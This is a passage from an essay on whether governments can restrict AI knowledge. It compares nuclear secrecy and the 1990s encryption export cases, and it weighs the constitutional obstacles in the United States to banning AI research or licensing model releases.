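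The laboratory kept the physicists away from classified work. They could communicate only in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that nobody's facial expression gave anything away. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the experiment was meant to last a year but took about three. It ended in 1967 with a design that the laboratory considered credible.

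The three physicists were unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, suggested not, and said that all three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, but they still succeeded despite secrecy and their own inexperience.

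However, they had only a design, and a country would also have needed nuclear material to build a bomb. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Physics students worldwide learn about fission, but only nine countries are known to have nuclear weapons. This suggests that controls on materials have done more to limit that spread than controls on knowledge, though most countries have also chosen not to build a bomb, and secrecy may have slowed some of the others.

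People who want to restrict AI chips often draw the same lesson, and the earlier evidence on compute supports part of it. But chips differ from nuclear material in several ways:

- **Ordinary uses.** Companies sell AI chips in large numbers for ordinary business, while few organisations have any use for weapons-grade uranium.
- **Copying.** Every bomb needs its own nuclear material. A trained model is a file, so one group can do the expensive training and thousands of others can copy the result.
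- **Substitution.** Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given standard, but no improvement in bomb design has done nearly as much to reduce the need for nuclear material.

New knowledge is more valuable in AI than in weapon design because it can replace some of the scarce chips. A rule that kept powerful new training methods secret might therefore achieve more than the Atomic Energy Act did, but a rule against teaching old methods would not, because everyone who has the chips already knows them.

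### Professors against the encryption rules

Encryption resembles AI more than nuclear weapons do, because it consists of mathematics and code and runs on ordinary computers. It turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s, the American government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because it feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use the software to hide their communications.

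Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which filled less than four printed pages. He wanted to publish it along with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both. He sued in 1995, and the department then decided that the paper had never needed one.

The export rules exempted a printed book containing encryption code, but not the same code on a floppy disk. Putting the code on a website counted as an export if people abroad could read it.

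In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a means of expression for cryptographers, much as equations are for mathematicians. The government could not require a licence to publish it under rules that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no review by a court.

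The court withdrew this ruling later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though writers often cite it as settled law. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place. Bernstein then challenged the new rules, and in 2003 a judge found that he had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

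Peter Junger's case was about teaching. He was a law professor in Ohio who taught a course on computers and the law and had written a short encryption program for it. *Preliminary Injunction* (1996), an order that his side drafted for the judge to sign, describes what he did for fear of breaking the rules. He made students certify that they were American citizens or permanent residents, and the only foreign students he admitted were some Canadians in 1994. He also refused to send his teaching materials to a colleague in China. This is Junger's account rather than a court's finding.

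By the same account, everything he wanted to teach except his own program was already in books, in libraries or on the internet. So the rule kept foreign students out of an American classroom, but people abroad could still get the published material. This is the closest historical example of conclusion B.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, also held that the Constitution protects source code, but said courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed in the meantime. Unlike the Bernstein ruling, this one was never withdrawn.

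### How export rules treat courses today

Most technical teaching never faced the restrictions that Bernstein and Junger fought. In 1999 the export rules already exempted published software, fundamental research and education, but the exemptions did not apply to encryption software. These exemptions are still in the Export Administration Regulations and cover nearly all the free material on deep learning.

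The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, so sharing it within an office can break export law. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

| Activity | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Stanford posts its CS336 lectures online | Exempt, as published information |
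| A Chinese student takes CS336 at Stanford | Exempt, as a course in the university's catalogue |
| A university team publishes a new training method | Exempt, as fundamental research |
| A company shows unpublished, controlled technology to a foreign employee | Deemed export, which may need a licence |

The exemptions leave published knowledge uncontrolled but let the government control some of what companies keep private, which is the distinction that matters for conclusion B. Because the exemptions are regulations, the government could narrow them, as it once did for encryption. Anyone challenging that change could rely on the Sixth Circuit's ruling.

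### Keeping out students from particular countries

Governments can also restrict who may study a subject. In December 2006, Resolution 1737 of the United Nations Security Council called on all countries to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in fields that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles. Resolution 2270, in 2016, went further by requiring countries to prevent such teaching of North Koreans, and it named some of the fields, including advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences.

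The Netherlands responded to the measure on Iran by barring Iranians from certain courses and nuclear sites unless a minister gave permission. A group of people of Iranian origin sued. In 2010, a court in The Hague ruled that the ban was unlawful discrimination because the government hadn't adequately justified treating all Iranian nationals as a risk. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012.

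Britain screens people individually instead. Since 2007, its Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate before studying certain sensitive subjects, though citizens of some allied countries are exempt. In the United States, President Trump used visa restrictions in May 2020 to bar Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. Undergraduates were exempt.

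It is hard to tell whether such measures work, because the number of people a country turns away doesn't measure what they learned afterwards. Someone who can't get a visa to study at Stanford can still watch CS336 at home, so exclusion would do little to stop them from becoming a practitioner. It could do more at the higher levels, where nearly all the known successes had expert supervisors and a lot of compute. But a country with good universities can supply both, and a visa ban would not have affected the many DeepSeek researchers who trained only in China.

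### The test for a ban on AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would probably treat two kinds of AI law. One would classify AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research, and the other would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The paper concludes that classification would be hard to defend. Scher works for MIRI, so this conclusion goes against his own side's interests.

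In the United States, the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which makes it difficult to restrict teaching and publishing. A law that punishes people after they publish something can be hard to defend, and an order that stops them from publishing is even harder. Such an order is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

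The standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court let them print it even though it was classified. So Congress couldn't block the publication of AI research just by declaring it secret. If a researcher outside the government insisted on publishing, officials would have to convince a judge that the particular publication met the standard.

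A lecture on backpropagation could never meet that standard, because thousands of books and videos already explain the method and one more explanation wouldn't cause any damage. Even the judge in the *Progressive* case, who was unusually willing to stop publication, relied on a finding that parts of the article weren't public.

A paper on a powerful new training method would be a closer case. But the government would struggle to argue that the harm was direct or immediate, because someone would first have to read the paper, obtain enough chips, train a dangerous model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. Mark and Scher note that the government had seen what nuclear weapons could do, and that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI by September 2025. They think a court would want hard evidence, and that speculative risks, even of human extinction, might not be enough.

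The Supreme Court has allowed one narrower restriction on teaching. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government forbid an American group to train two foreign organisations in law and peaceful conflict resolution, because the government had listed both as terrorist groups. The judges did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Congress could probably ban training a listed terrorist group in machine learning on the same basis. The ruling gives much less support to a ban on teaching the public.

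### Why licensing models is easier to defend

Requiring a license to release a model has a better chance of surviving in court, partly because a model's weights may not count as speech. Mark and Scher argue that training code is probably protected, since engineers write it for one another to read, but that weights are billions of numbers that only a machine can use. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher write that the court refused to protect it, so this part of their argument has less support than it seems to.

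Even if courts did protect weights, a licensing requirement would still let developers release a model once they had shown it was safe, so it would not be an outright ban. The test courts applied would depend on what the law targeted.

| Measure | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Stopping a researcher from publishing a paper | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licensing models according to what they say | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary |
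| Licensing models according to what they can do | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it |

The third test is the easiest to pass. Mark and Scher point out that courts have accepted road safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify. But a language model does almost everything by producing text. Checking whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon means checking what it says, so a court might apply the stricter standard.

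The encryption rules in Bernstein's case were also a licensing scheme, and the judges objected to them mainly because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and take as long as they liked to decide. Mark and Scher advise Congress to include clear criteria, prompt decisions and a right to go to court in a licensing law, with the government having to justify a refusal there.

Congress would need to pass a new law for either policy. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has such permission for advanced AI. Even with a new law, ordinary procedure could take about eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. A White House office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comments often take another 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Over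 those eight months, better methods could halve the compute a given model needs, so a limit on compute could be badly out of date on the day it took effect. Congress could shorten the process or exempt the agency from parts of it.

### Restrictions in China

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. The constitution protects scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. The government can also require licences to export technology, and in August 2020 it extended this requirement to several AI techniques, including the kind that apps such as TikTok use to recommend videos.

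The Chinese government has nevertheless chosen to expand AI teaching and has let DeepSeek publish its methods and models. An American ban on publishing would not bind Chinese researchers, just as the 1939 pact did not bind Joliot. Students in the United States could keep learning from Chinese papers unless the U.S. government also tried to stop them from reading those papers, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as authors.
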